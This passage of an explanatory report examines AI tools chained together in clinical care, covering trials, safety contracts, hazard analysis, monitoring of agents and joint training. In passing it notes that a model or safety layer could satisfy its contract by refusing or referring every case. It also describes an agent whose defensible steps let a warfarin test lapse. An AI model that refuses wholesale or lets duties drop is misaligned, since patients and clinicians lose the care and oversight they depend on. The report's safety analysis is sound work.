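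The trial's best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. Five fewer would be a valuable result for a tool that cost about four US cents per patient. The researchers designed the trial to detect a much larger effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. The trial was also too small to reveal rare harms, as only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. Detecting a modest effect on these outcomes might take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

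Better decisions can be hard to detect in outcomes, as a rough calculation shows. If the tool prevents a treatment error in 7 of every 100 visits, as the 2025 study suggests, and one such error in 50 causes a treatment failure within two weeks, failures would fall by 1.4 per 1,000 visits. With a starting rate of 2%, a trial would need about 300,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that drop, and more after allowing for the grouping of patients by officer. The one-in-50 figure is a guess, but a low figure is plausible because many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Others, such as high blood pressure, do their damage over years, too slowly for a 14-day follow-up to capture.

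A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given a red alert. They judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel thought the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of these were cases of full compliance, so in at least 521 of the other 805 cases the panel disagreed with an officer who had not fully complied. This is the reverse of automation bias, and it means that much of the tool's good advice may never have reached a patient. Some officers may have had reasons that the record didn't show, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test.

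Patients were also lost at later steps. In the control group, officers classified 1,578 people as at risk of diabetes, of whom 92 had a test. In the AI group, the figures were 1,447 and 74. Because only about one in 20 of these people had a test in either group, a tool that identified risk better would have made little difference to the rest.

### Lung cancer in England

In England, a GP may request a chest X-ray for a patient with a persistent cough. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer reports on the X-ray. If it looks suspicious, national guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. A clinic appointment, further tests and a meeting of specialists may follow before anyone can confirm cancer.

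*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a trial of whether AI could speed up this sequence. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five hospital trusts, and 558 patients were found to have lung cancer. An AI product, qXR, read every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its findings. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to the X-rays it had flagged as abnormal so they could report on those first. The trial therefore tested AI prioritisation, not whether using AI is better than not using it.

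| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Time to a CT scan is longer than time to diagnosis because it includes scans unrelated to the X-ray, such as those after an emergency visit for something else months later. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from about 17% faster to 16% slower, so the trial does not rule out diagnosis being about a week faster or slower.

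Simple arithmetic makes a gain of a week unlikely, though. If a step takes up a share *s* of the total time, and a tool shortens that step by a share *c*, the total falls by *s* × *c*. Reporting took 47 hours, or about 4.3% of the 46 days to diagnosis, and prioritisation shortened it by 27%:

0.043 × 0.27 ≈ 0.012

The 13 hours saved are therefore about 1% of the pathway. Even instant reporting would have saved only two days if nothing else had changed. These figures are approximate because 47 hours is the median for all X-rays, and the time saved on those the AI flagged may have been more than 13 hours.

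Getting a report hours earlier may not speed up the rest of a patient's care. If a clinic sees new patients on Tuesdays, a report that arrives on Thursday morning instead of Thursday night does not bring the appointment forward. According to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, principal investigator Nick Woznitza said the bottleneck was "everything that happens next": telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting. Only 477 patients had their CT scans within the 72-hour limit, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

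The researchers had hoped that patients would get CT scans sooner. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), describes patients waiting at the hospital for their results and having a CT the same day "if possible". But the team deliberately left each hospital's CT arrangements unchanged, so that they could tell how much of any improvement came from the AI. The final results showed no difference in the time to a CT scan, contrary to the title of an early news report, Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, which appeared when the trial had randomised nearly 72,000 X-rays.

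An earlier trial, radioX, used no AI but changed what happened after the report. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned half-day sessions at one London hospital to immediate or standard reporting. In the immediate sessions, radiographers aimed to report before the patient left and offered anyone with a suspicious X-ray a CT that day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in the immediate sessions and 63 days in the standard sessions.

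Faster reporting alone can hardly explain this. Standard reports took a median of one hour, so the immediate sessions saved about an hour at that step, far less than in LungIMPACT. But a patient can go home in that hour, and then someone has to contact her and book another visit. The offer of a same-day scan probably mattered much more than the speed of the report. The size of the benefit is uncertain because only 49 patients had lung cancer. The slowest quarter of diagnoses took at least 70 days in the immediate group and 78 in the standard group, a much smaller difference than between the medians.

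LungIMPACT also suggests a loss of information that prioritisation could not fix. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human report called it normal. These patients' median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both the AI and the report called abnormal. If all 53 had been diagnosed as quickly as that second group, the average time to diagnosis for all 558 would have fallen by roughly six days, many times the half-day saved on reporting.

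That figure is optimistic, because these cancers may have been harder to see or slower to cause symptoms. Following up every flag would also burden patients and take up scanner time. Among X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, expert reviewers judged 5,783 of the AI's 7,089 nodule flags to be false. The researchers knew of only a few definite errors by the human reader. Even so, a hospital might gain more by working out which of these flags are worth a second look than by moving all of them up the queue.

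### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Standard breast screening in both countries already divides each decision between two radiologists, who both read the mammogram. Women with suspicious findings return for more tests. AI can change how many people read an image or when a reader has to reconsider.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Radiologists in the AI group carried out 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group (EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial*). They also found more cancers,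 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

The rate of *interval cancers* is a better measure of benefit than the number of cancers found, because some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next round or within two years. They include cancers that the whole chain of AI and radiologists missed, as well as fast-growing ones that were not yet visible at screening.

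Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse. It narrowly showed this, but did not show that AI was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", gives the counts as 82 and 93. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers said the study was not powered to show superiority (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

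Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no change in specificity (98.5% in both groups). These results fit together because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 81%

Sensitivity can therefore rise because screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. So only about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years. The others may have been found before the next screening round would have caught them, which could spare women harsher treatment, or they may have been growing so slowly that finding them did no good.

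*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. But small invasive cancers can also grow slowly. Later screening rounds will help settle this, because fewer cancers should turn up in the next round if AI finds them early. MASAI has no results on deaths from breast cancer.

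In the German **PRAIM** study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) studied a different arrangement in 461,818 women. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose to use an AI-supported viewer. One model tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. A second model, the "safety net", showed no alert until a radiologist had called an image unsuspicious. If the model's assessment differed strongly from hers, it then marked the area for her to re-examine.

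The safety net follows the principle that a reader should make a judgement before seeing the machine's. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its warnings and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women in the accepted cases had breast cancer. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would have been missed without the safety net, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal.

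After adjustment, PRAIM's AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women and its control group 5.7, an increase of 17.6%. Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The unadjusted figures are less favourable to AI, with 6.4 cancers against 6.0 and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. The study was not randomised, and radiologists often chose the viewer after seeing the AI's tag. Some read the images tagged as normal in the AI viewer and used their usual software for the rest, partly because colleagues could then see their markings more easily when they met to discuss suspicious cases.

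The researchers corrected for this by adjusting for which radiologists read each image and how the AI had tagged it. Their checks support the correction, but the correction more than doubles the estimated gain in detection, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI even though it included over four times as many women. More than half of the extra cancers were *in situ*, meaning confined to the milk ducts, and some of those never become dangerous. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

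The benefit also depends on how a programme uses the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by only about 4%. In a Korean programme where a single radiologist reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The reviewers advise against averaging such results because the studies tested different arrangements.

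### Bottlenecks and endpoints

These studies differ in where patients lost time or care, whether anyone changed the later steps, and how large an effect they could detect.

| Study | Likely bottleneck | Change to later steps | What the endpoint could register |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult trial | Officers acting on advice; tests that did not follow | None | A large fall in failures within 14 days |
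| LungIMPACT | CT scans, clinics and meetings | None | A gain of a week or more, but not half a day |
| radioX (no AI) | Bringing patients back for CT | CT offered the same day | A large gain, from 49 cancers |
| MASAI | Radiologists' time and missed cancers | Risk score set the number of readers | More cancers found; a large fall in interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Missed cancers | Warning prompted a second look | More cancers found |

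A bottleneck explains the LungIMPACT result well, but it explains the Kenyan result less well because that trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. The breast screening studies had two advantages: the AI's output directly changed the next reader's work, and the programmes already had an organised route from a suspicious image to further tests. But their clearest gains were in cancers detected, a result close to the AI's own task. LungIMPACT was a harder test because it measured a result several steps later, and it might have been reported as a success if the measurements had stopped at the 13 hours.

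LungIMPACT and radioX offer the best comparison because they concern the same disease in the same health service, though they differ in their hospitals, years and numbers of patients. A trial could test the explanation directly by randomly assigning days to four arrangements: the usual pathway, AI prioritisation alone, reserved same-day CT slots alone, or both. If the bottleneck lies after the report, prioritisation alone should again achieve little, while the slots should shorten the time to diagnosis. Comparing the combined arrangement with slots alone would show whether AI adds anything once the slots exist. AI might help by identifying patients who should stay for a scan before they leave.

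None of these trials randomly assigned patients to a chain in which one AI tool's output became another's input. PRAIM's product contains two models, but both take the mammogram itself as input. So the trials provide no evidence on whether errors in linked tools grow, shrink or cancel in real care, as they do in the laboratory experiments and simulations.

None of them made patients' own priorities a main outcome either. The Kenyan researchers came closest when they surveyed 826 patients about how well the officer had communicated and how satisfied they were. The median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Mrs Pardo might also give her visit a 4, and if the hospital then stopped her bleeding, her treatment could count as a success under the trial's main outcome even if her husband had spent the night alone.

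## Can a chain be shown to be safe part by part?

Engineers can seldom test every combination of parts in a large system, so they often specify each part, check that it meets its specification, and derive a claim about the whole from the specifications. Safety is *compositional* when that derivation works. A hospital could then replace one scribe with another without testing the whole chain again.

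### Contracts for the scribe and the diagnostic model

The main tool for this is the *assume-guarantee contract*, a statement of what a component is guaranteed to do if its inputs meet stated conditions. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares it to a datasheet, which guarantees performance only under certain operating conditions.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, write a contract as a pair (A, G), where A stands for the assumptions and G for the guarantees. A component meets its contract if, whenever A is true, G is true as well. Suppose that component 1, with contract (A₁, G₁), feeds component 2, with contract (A₂, G₂). The simplest rule for chaining them is:

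if A₁ and G₁ together imply A₂, then whenever A₁ is true, G₁ and G₂ are both true

The proof follows the chain. If A₁ is true, component 1 delivers G₁. A₁ and G₁ make A₂ true, so component 2 delivers G₂.

Often the first component supplies only part of what the second requires. Incer and colleagues prove a more general rule for this case. The designer looks for an extra condition E that, together with the first component's assumption A₁ and guarantee G₁, implies the second's assumption A₂. The chain then guarantees G₁ and G₂ whenever A₁ and E are both true.

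Two contracts for Mrs Pardo's chain might read as follows:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | The recording is audible | The note contains every symptom that anyone mentions in English |
| Diagnostic model | The note contains every symptom the patient reported | The true cause is among its five leading diagnoses |

The scribe's guarantee does not imply the diagnostic model's assumption, because Mrs Pardo reports her symptoms in Spanish. The missing condition, E, is that the interpreter repeats every symptom in English. The guarantee for the whole chain therefore depends on the interpreter, who is not mentioned in either contract.

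Suppose the interpreter leaves out the black stools. The scribe still meets its contract because it records every symptom spoken in English. But the diagnostic model's assumption is now false, so its contract allows any answer, including a clot in the lung. The pipeline misses the bleed even though both tools meet their contracts.

*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) uses contracts to find the cause of such failures. Each contract gets a verdict of "active" if its assumptions and guarantees were both true, "fail" if only the assumptions were true, and "idle" if the assumptions were false. Here the scribe's contract is active and the diagnostic model's is idle, so neither tool is at fault. An investigator would find a failed contract only if the interpreter also had a contract, and could confirm the failure only from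 a record of what Mrs Pardo said in Spanish.

Contract algebra can also work backwards. Incer and colleagues' software takes the guarantee wanted from the whole chain and the contracts of its existing parts, and computes what a missing part would have to guarantee. If a hospital required that someone ask who depends on a patient at home before admitting her, this calculation would show that no component does so. But someone would first have to think of that requirement, because a proof covers only the guarantees people wrote down. A chain could pass the proof and still leave Mrs Pardo's husband alone at home.

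A hospital can also miss a danger if it checks each tool's safety separately without comparing the contracts. Suppose one agent can draft prescriptions and another can mark prescriptions as approved by a doctor. Neither can issue an unapproved drug alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can be safe separately and unsafe together, using an example with two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one that requires both. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, and concedes that the underlying mathematics is not new.

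The proof is consistent with the chaining rule, because that rule compares the parts with each other instead of approving them one at a time. Spera also gives an efficient way to compute everything a set of tools can do together. This method requires a complete list of which capabilities combine to produce new ones, and a hospital that buys from several vendors may not be able to compile that list.

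### Promises about language

A program could not check the two contracts above, although they look precise. Mrs Pardo might say that she has felt "not quite herself", and a note listing every such remark would be too long to use. A realistic contract would promise every *clinically relevant* symptom, but which symptoms are relevant depends on the diagnosis, which nobody has made at that point.

According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), methods for ordinary software do not carry over directly to AI agents, because people specify agents in natural-language prompts and their behaviour is partly random. The range of possible inputs is also harder to state than a thermometer's, because a consultation may include two people talking at once, or a wife describing her husband's symptoms along with her own.

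Since the same input can lead to different outputs, a contract can't demand one exact answer. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that accept any of a class of valid results, including a qualified refusal to answer or a referral to a person. That suits medicine, but a diagnostic model could keep such a contract by referring every patient to a clinician. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own proposal (*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, 2026), since a safety layer could meet its contract by blocking every action. A useful contract must therefore also limit refusals.

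Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts to tolerate small violations, so that a slightly false assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires measuring how far one behaviour is from another. Engineers can do that for speeds and temperatures, but nobody has a suitable measure for meaning. Counting changed words would not work, because "reports black stools" and "denies black stools" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

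It is also unclear how much tests can establish. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether methods for testing ordinary requirements can be extended soundly to contracts. In practice, testing the diagnostic model on complete notes does not show how often real notes are complete.

### What ordinary code can enforce

Ordinary code can enforce some promises without any judgement about meaning. For example, it can block an order if the dose is above a limit, the patient number does not match the open record, or a required field is empty.

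Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, extend such checks to sequences of actions. Their system, ContrAgent, monitors the commands an agent sends to other software. It turns each rule into a small program that tracks what has happened so far and blocks any action that would break the rule in a way no later action could fix. A clinic could use it to require a current haemoglobin result before any new order for an anticoagulant. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards, and far faster. It also always produces the same result for the same record.

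Such rules can guarantee that an entry exists, but not that it is true. If a clinic required an entry about black stools for every patient on an anticoagulant, the false denials that both scribes wrote in the interpreter study would pass the check.

If a promise can't hold every time, the contract can state the probability that it holds. Bensalem and colleagues multiply these probabilities, each measured only on cases where the earlier promises held, as in the calculation of compounded errors above.

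Suppose that the interpreter conveys every symptom in 95% of visits. The scribe records them all in 90% of those visits, and the model lists the true cause in 92% of the visits where the note is complete. All three steps succeed in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 79%, of visits. In the other 21%, the contracts do not guarantee a correct diagnosis, but the model may still be right, so 79% is a minimum success rate, not an estimate of the actual one.

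Bensalem and colleagues point out that when a vendor replaces a model, the contracts keep their structure, but someone has to estimate the probabilities again.

### Working backwards from harm

A safety argument based on contracts builds up from the parts, whereas *hazard analysis* can start from what must not happen to the patient or from what could go wrong between the parts.

One long-established method, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. Analysts take each flow in a system and use a fixed list of guide words to ask how it could depart from what the designers intended. For notes sent to the diagnostic model, "no" means the note never arrives, "part of" means it lacks a symptom, "other than" means it belongs to another patient, and "late" means it arrives after the decision.

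*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for *unsafe control actions*, which are decisions or commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Finally they ask why a controller might take each one. A controller can be a person or a program, and an action can be unsafe even if nothing has malfunctioned.

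For Mrs Pardo, one loss would be a severe haemorrhage, and one hazard would be that she receives more anticoagulant while she is bleeding. Her clinician controls treatment by approving or rejecting the recommendation tool's proposals. The clinician's feedback comes from the note, the test results, and Mrs Pardo herself through the interpreter. STPA's four standard questions then apply to the clinician's approval of an anticoagulant:

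| How the action can go wrong | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The clinician does not approve it | Mrs Pardo has a clot and goes untreated |
| The clinician approves it | Mrs Pardo is bleeding |
| The clinician approves it at the wrong time | Her haemoglobin result has not arrived |
| The approval lasts too long | She starts to bleed during the course of treatment |

In the second row, a competent clinician might approve the drug because the note records that Mrs Pardo denied having black stools, when the interpreter had shortened the question. Or her low haemoglobin might be on another screen. Or the diagnostic model might have ranked a clot slightly above a bleed but passed only the word "clot" to the recommendation tool. Each cause calls for a different safeguard: asking her again, showing the haemoglobin result beside the proposal, or passing on the uncertainty with the diagnosis. Code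 can enforce the second, but it can't check whether the clinician's question reached Mrs Pardo intact.

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to a clinician working with a diagnostic tool that explains its answers. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. The unsafe actions include the clinician failing to review the output properly and dismissing the tool's advice altogether. Hagiwara and colleagues argue that STPA represents feedback and human judgement more explicitly than HAZOP does.

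The paper also proposes treating disagreement between two methods of explaining a model's answer as a warning sign that the clinician should take a closer look. In a test on 40 images of skin lesions, two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.01. The paper treats 0.4 or less as low agreement, so the great majority of the images must have counted as suspicious. Its example of a case that deserves extra review scored 0.363, nearly three times the average. A warning that appears for almost every patient will not help a clinician choose which ones to re-examine.

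No clinicians took part in the evaluation, and Hagiwara and colleagues did not check whether low agreement went with wrong diagnoses. Their list of unsafe actions is more useful than the signal, but it covers only one handoff. They left out the patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment, so their analysis could not have found an interpreter's omission. STPA covers the whole system only if the analysts include all of it.

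### Errors that another part makes harmless

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and lists the assumptions behind each. Hazard analysis can identify the dangers it must address, and contracts and tests can provide some of the evidence. The safety case must also explain why the remaining errors are tolerable, which a list of test scores does not do.

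*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides this kind of evidence for IGUANA, a tool that sorts microscope slides of bowel biopsies into normal and abnormal. The plan is for slides it classifies as normal to receive an automatic report without a pathologist seeing them. A false alarm would do little damage because a pathologist would correct it, but nobody would check a missed abnormality.

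IGUANA missed abnormalities on 220 of 5,054 slides from 2,080 NHS patients. These misses affected 7.9% of the patients, which looks far too many for unsupervised use. Pathologists and bowel surgeons worked out what would have happened to each patient. In 129 cases, IGUANA had assessed all the biopsies from the same examination, so the reviewers could judge the effect on the patient as a whole.

| Likely harm from the missed slides | Patients, of 129 |
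|---|---|
| None | 114 (88.4%) |
| Minimal | 10 |
| Minor | 3 |
| Moderate | 1 |
| Major | 1 |

The most common reason a miss caused no harm, noted 40 times, was that other biopsies from the same patient showed the disease. Another, noted 39 times, was that the miss was a low-risk polyp the doctor had already removed. When the reviewers instead treated each missed slide as the patient's only one, they judged that 57.1% would have caused some harm. In this case, judging the component alone made it look more dangerous than it was.

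If the same proportions apply to every patient with a missed slide, about 1 in 110 of all the patients would have come to some harm, and about 1 in 800 would have come to moderate or major harm. The second figure depends on two patients. The reviewers also knew the original diagnoses when they judged hypothetical harm, and the team included people from Histofy, a pathology AI company.

The safety argument depends on how the clinic works as well as on IGUANA. If doctors started taking one biopsy per patient instead of six, IGUANA's accuracy per slide might not change, but the main protection would disappear. The safety case should therefore state the assumption that each patient has several biopsies, and the hospital should check that this remains true.

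In clinical use, later steps catch some errors and miss others. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that preceded the randomised trial described earlier. Reviewers found harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits, and the advice reached the final record in 67 of them. Clinicians can stop harmful advice, as they did in the other 48 visits, but a safety case that relied on them to do so would be weak.

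### A safe series of steps that ends badly

Each action in a patient's care can be acceptable while the course of care as a whole is not. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with an invented patient on warfarin, an anticoagulant that requires regular blood tests. The test result, called the INR, indicates how slowly the blood clots.

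The patient has been stable but is travelling when a test falls due. An agent, following a protocol that a clinician approved, takes four steps:

1. it postpones the test briefly
2. it continues the usual dose
3. it tells the patient that the last INR was in the right range
4. it closes the task of contacting the patient, which it has completed

Each step is defensible. But closing the task may delete the only reminder, the postponed test may be no one's responsibility, and the patient may take an old result as proof that all is well now. The patient could then go months without a test, even though no step contained a wrong statement or a forbidden action.

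A contract can express the missing requirement that every postponed test eventually lead to a result that a clinician has reviewed. ContrAgent can monitor rules like this. It treats the duty as pending until the session ends, then reports a failure if it is still unmet. But warfarin treatment can last for years and involve many sessions and several agents, so the contract needs a deadline, and a record of the duty must outlast the agent that created it.

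Liu and Liu propose an "obligation ledger" that lists each outstanding action with a deadline and a responsible person. An entry stays open until someone verifies that the action was done or cancels it with a clinical reason. Software outside the agent checks the deadlines, because a monitor that blocks actions cannot catch the agent's failure to arrange a test. If the deadline is near and no test is arranged, the agent loses permission to postpone again or change the dose, though it can still contact the patient. The case then goes to a clinician, who must reconstruct what has happened and accept responsibility. This handover is meant to happen while there is still time to correct the course of care.

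The proposal is conceptual, and Liu and Liu say it needs testing against existing safeguards. It could produce so many alerts that clinicians approve them without thinking. Liu and Liu expect it to add little for a single decision that a clinician reviews at the end.

To test such a system, researchers would have to examine its *trajectory*, the whole sequence of actions and their consequences. Liu and Liu suggest introducing problems such as a failed phone call or a sudden deterioration, and interrupting the agent at random to see whether a clinician can take over safely. Task completion rates are a poor substitute for examining the trajectory. On PatientAgentBench, a test they cite, systems completed 93% to 100% of tasks but scored 32% to 88% on triage quality.

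Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, also argue for validating whole trajectories. They classified 262 papers on the validation of AI agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour but only 14 about whether a system remains acceptable over time. Only one reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of research, not its quality. Even so, the counts suggest that hospitals will find few established methods for testing a system over months of care.

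### Testing again after every update

If failures arise between components, the natural response is to test the whole chain, but this takes a lot of clinicians' time. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that serious failures affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It needs about 3,000 cases in a row without one, because at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance of that happening is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Mrs Pardo's chain has five software tools. If vendors update each one monthly on different days, the chain changes 60 times a year, and fully testing it after each update would take 180,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, that is 30,000 hours of review a year, or the work of about 17 full-time clinicians.

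Installing all five updates on the same day each month would cut this to 36,000 cases and 6,000 hours. The hospital could save more by replaying stored cases with known outcomes and scoring them automatically. But a stored case can't show how a clinician would respond to a new draft, or what Mrs Pardo would have said if the triage tool had asked a different question.

Contracts can reduce the work further. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes tracing a changed condition to the contracts whose proofs rely on it. If a coding tool changes but no clinical component uses its output, the hospital probably doesn't need to rerun the diagnosis tests. A new scribe, however, affects every component that reads the note. Tracing works only if the list of connections between components is complete, and feedback loops like those described earlier are easy to leave out.

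*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. For an update, a hospital could check the fixed rules first, then replay a few hundred difficult cases through the whole chain, then run the new version silently beside the old one, and finally use it for a small share of patients. A few hundred cases can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but they can catch a large deterioration before it reaches many people. The hospital would have to find rarer failures by monitoring after release, when some patients would already have been exposed to them.

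Assuming monthly updates may be too pessimistic for some tools. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which only 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had received a software update. Scribes change more often, and their vendors don't always announce the changes.

A hospital also can't test every part of the chain, because its insurers and outside agencies run their own software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that failures can arise between organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach. For the tools it buys, a hospital can at least insist on advance notice of every change, so that its staff know when to run the tests.

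## How can a pipeline be built around the whole decision?

Tests and contracts can reveal that a chain is unsafe, but they don't fix it. To build a better one, Mrs Pardo's clinic could train its tools together, change what they pass on, give them a shared record, or change who may make which decisions.

### Training for the final result

Developers often train language models by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). People compare two of a model's answers, and training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. In a chain of models, people may see only the final result. If a clinician prefers one treatment plan to another, it isn't obvious how the scribe should change, because it wrote only the notes the plans were based on.

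Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, treat everything a chain produces in one run as a single long answer. Suppose a scribe turns a consultation x into a note y, and a second model turns both into a plan z. The probability of this note and this plan is

p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) × p₂(z | x, y)

where p₁ describes the scribe and p₂ the second model. The method, SysDPO, takes pairs of runs in which people preferred run A to run B, and minimises the average of

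−log σ( β × [ log( p(A) / p₀(A) ) − log( p(B) / p₀(B) ) ] )

p₀ is the probability before training, β limits how far training moves the chain, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each model has its own terms in the formula. If both runs contain the same note, the scribe's terms cancel and only the second model changes. If the notes differ, training makes run A's note more likely, even if it was the worse note and a good plan made up for it. These errors should average out over many comparisons, but there may not be many for an unusual kind of case.

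Wang and colleagues tested SysDPO on pictures and general instructions. In one test, a language model wrote three captions for an image generator to draw, and the pictures had to show a steady progression, such as a cat getting angrier. The order was right in 32% of cases before training, 65% after training the language model alone, and 73% after training both. But generating four sequences and keeping the best one reached 67% without any training. In a test with two language models, the jointly trained pair beat the reference answers 19.8% of the time and the separately trained pair 16.6%, a difference of about six of the 193 test prompts. The paper mentions healthcare only as a possible future use.

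Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, give each component a score of its own. The aim is to choose settings v = (v₁, …, v_K) for the K components that maximise the expected final score:

E[ R(x, f(x; v)) ]

Here f(x; v) is the chain's output for input x, and R scores that output. A setting can be a prompt, a choice of model, a numerical option or a model's internal weights. Each component *k* also gets a local reward r_k, which should rank its possible outputs by how well the whole chain does with them. For any two outputs *a* and *b* from the same input,

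if r_k(a) ≥ r_k(b), then E[R | a] ≥ E[R | b]

The software learns the scribe's local reward by generating two notes from the same consultation, running the rest of the chain several times from each, and labeling as better the note that leads to the higher average final score. It can then use this reward to tune the scribe without running the whole chain every time. It keeps a change only if the final score improves on a small set of test cases. It then updates the local rewards, because notes that suited the old diagnostic model may not work as well after that model changes.

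Optimas beat the best alternative by an average of 11.92% in relative terms across five tasks. Two tasks used biomedical material, but neither involved patient care. On one of these, answering questions about research abstracts, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 69.1%, though choosing a better model for each component had already brought it to 67.9%. The better of two outputs was ranked higher by the local rewards only 65% of the time on this task, compared with 50% for guessing.

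Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. The clinic described earlier, with strict triage and no second test, was already at such a point and could improve only by changing both at once.

A hospital would also struggle to supply the final score. It can't treat Mrs Pardo twice, from two different notes, and compare the results. Clinicians could judge which plan looks better, but Optimas used the equivalent of about 520 full runs on the research questions, which would take about 87 hours at ten minutes of a clinician's time per run. If the hospital used a poor proxy such as cost instead, joint training would optimize every component for it. SysDPO also needs access to the models' internal weights, which a vendor may refuse, whereas Optimas can work with prompts and settings alone.

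Zhu and colleagues argue that linking a medical agent to another archive or specialist tool often improves it more than spending the same effort on another round of training, so adding such links may be a better place to start.

### Notes that keep the source, the doubt and the wish

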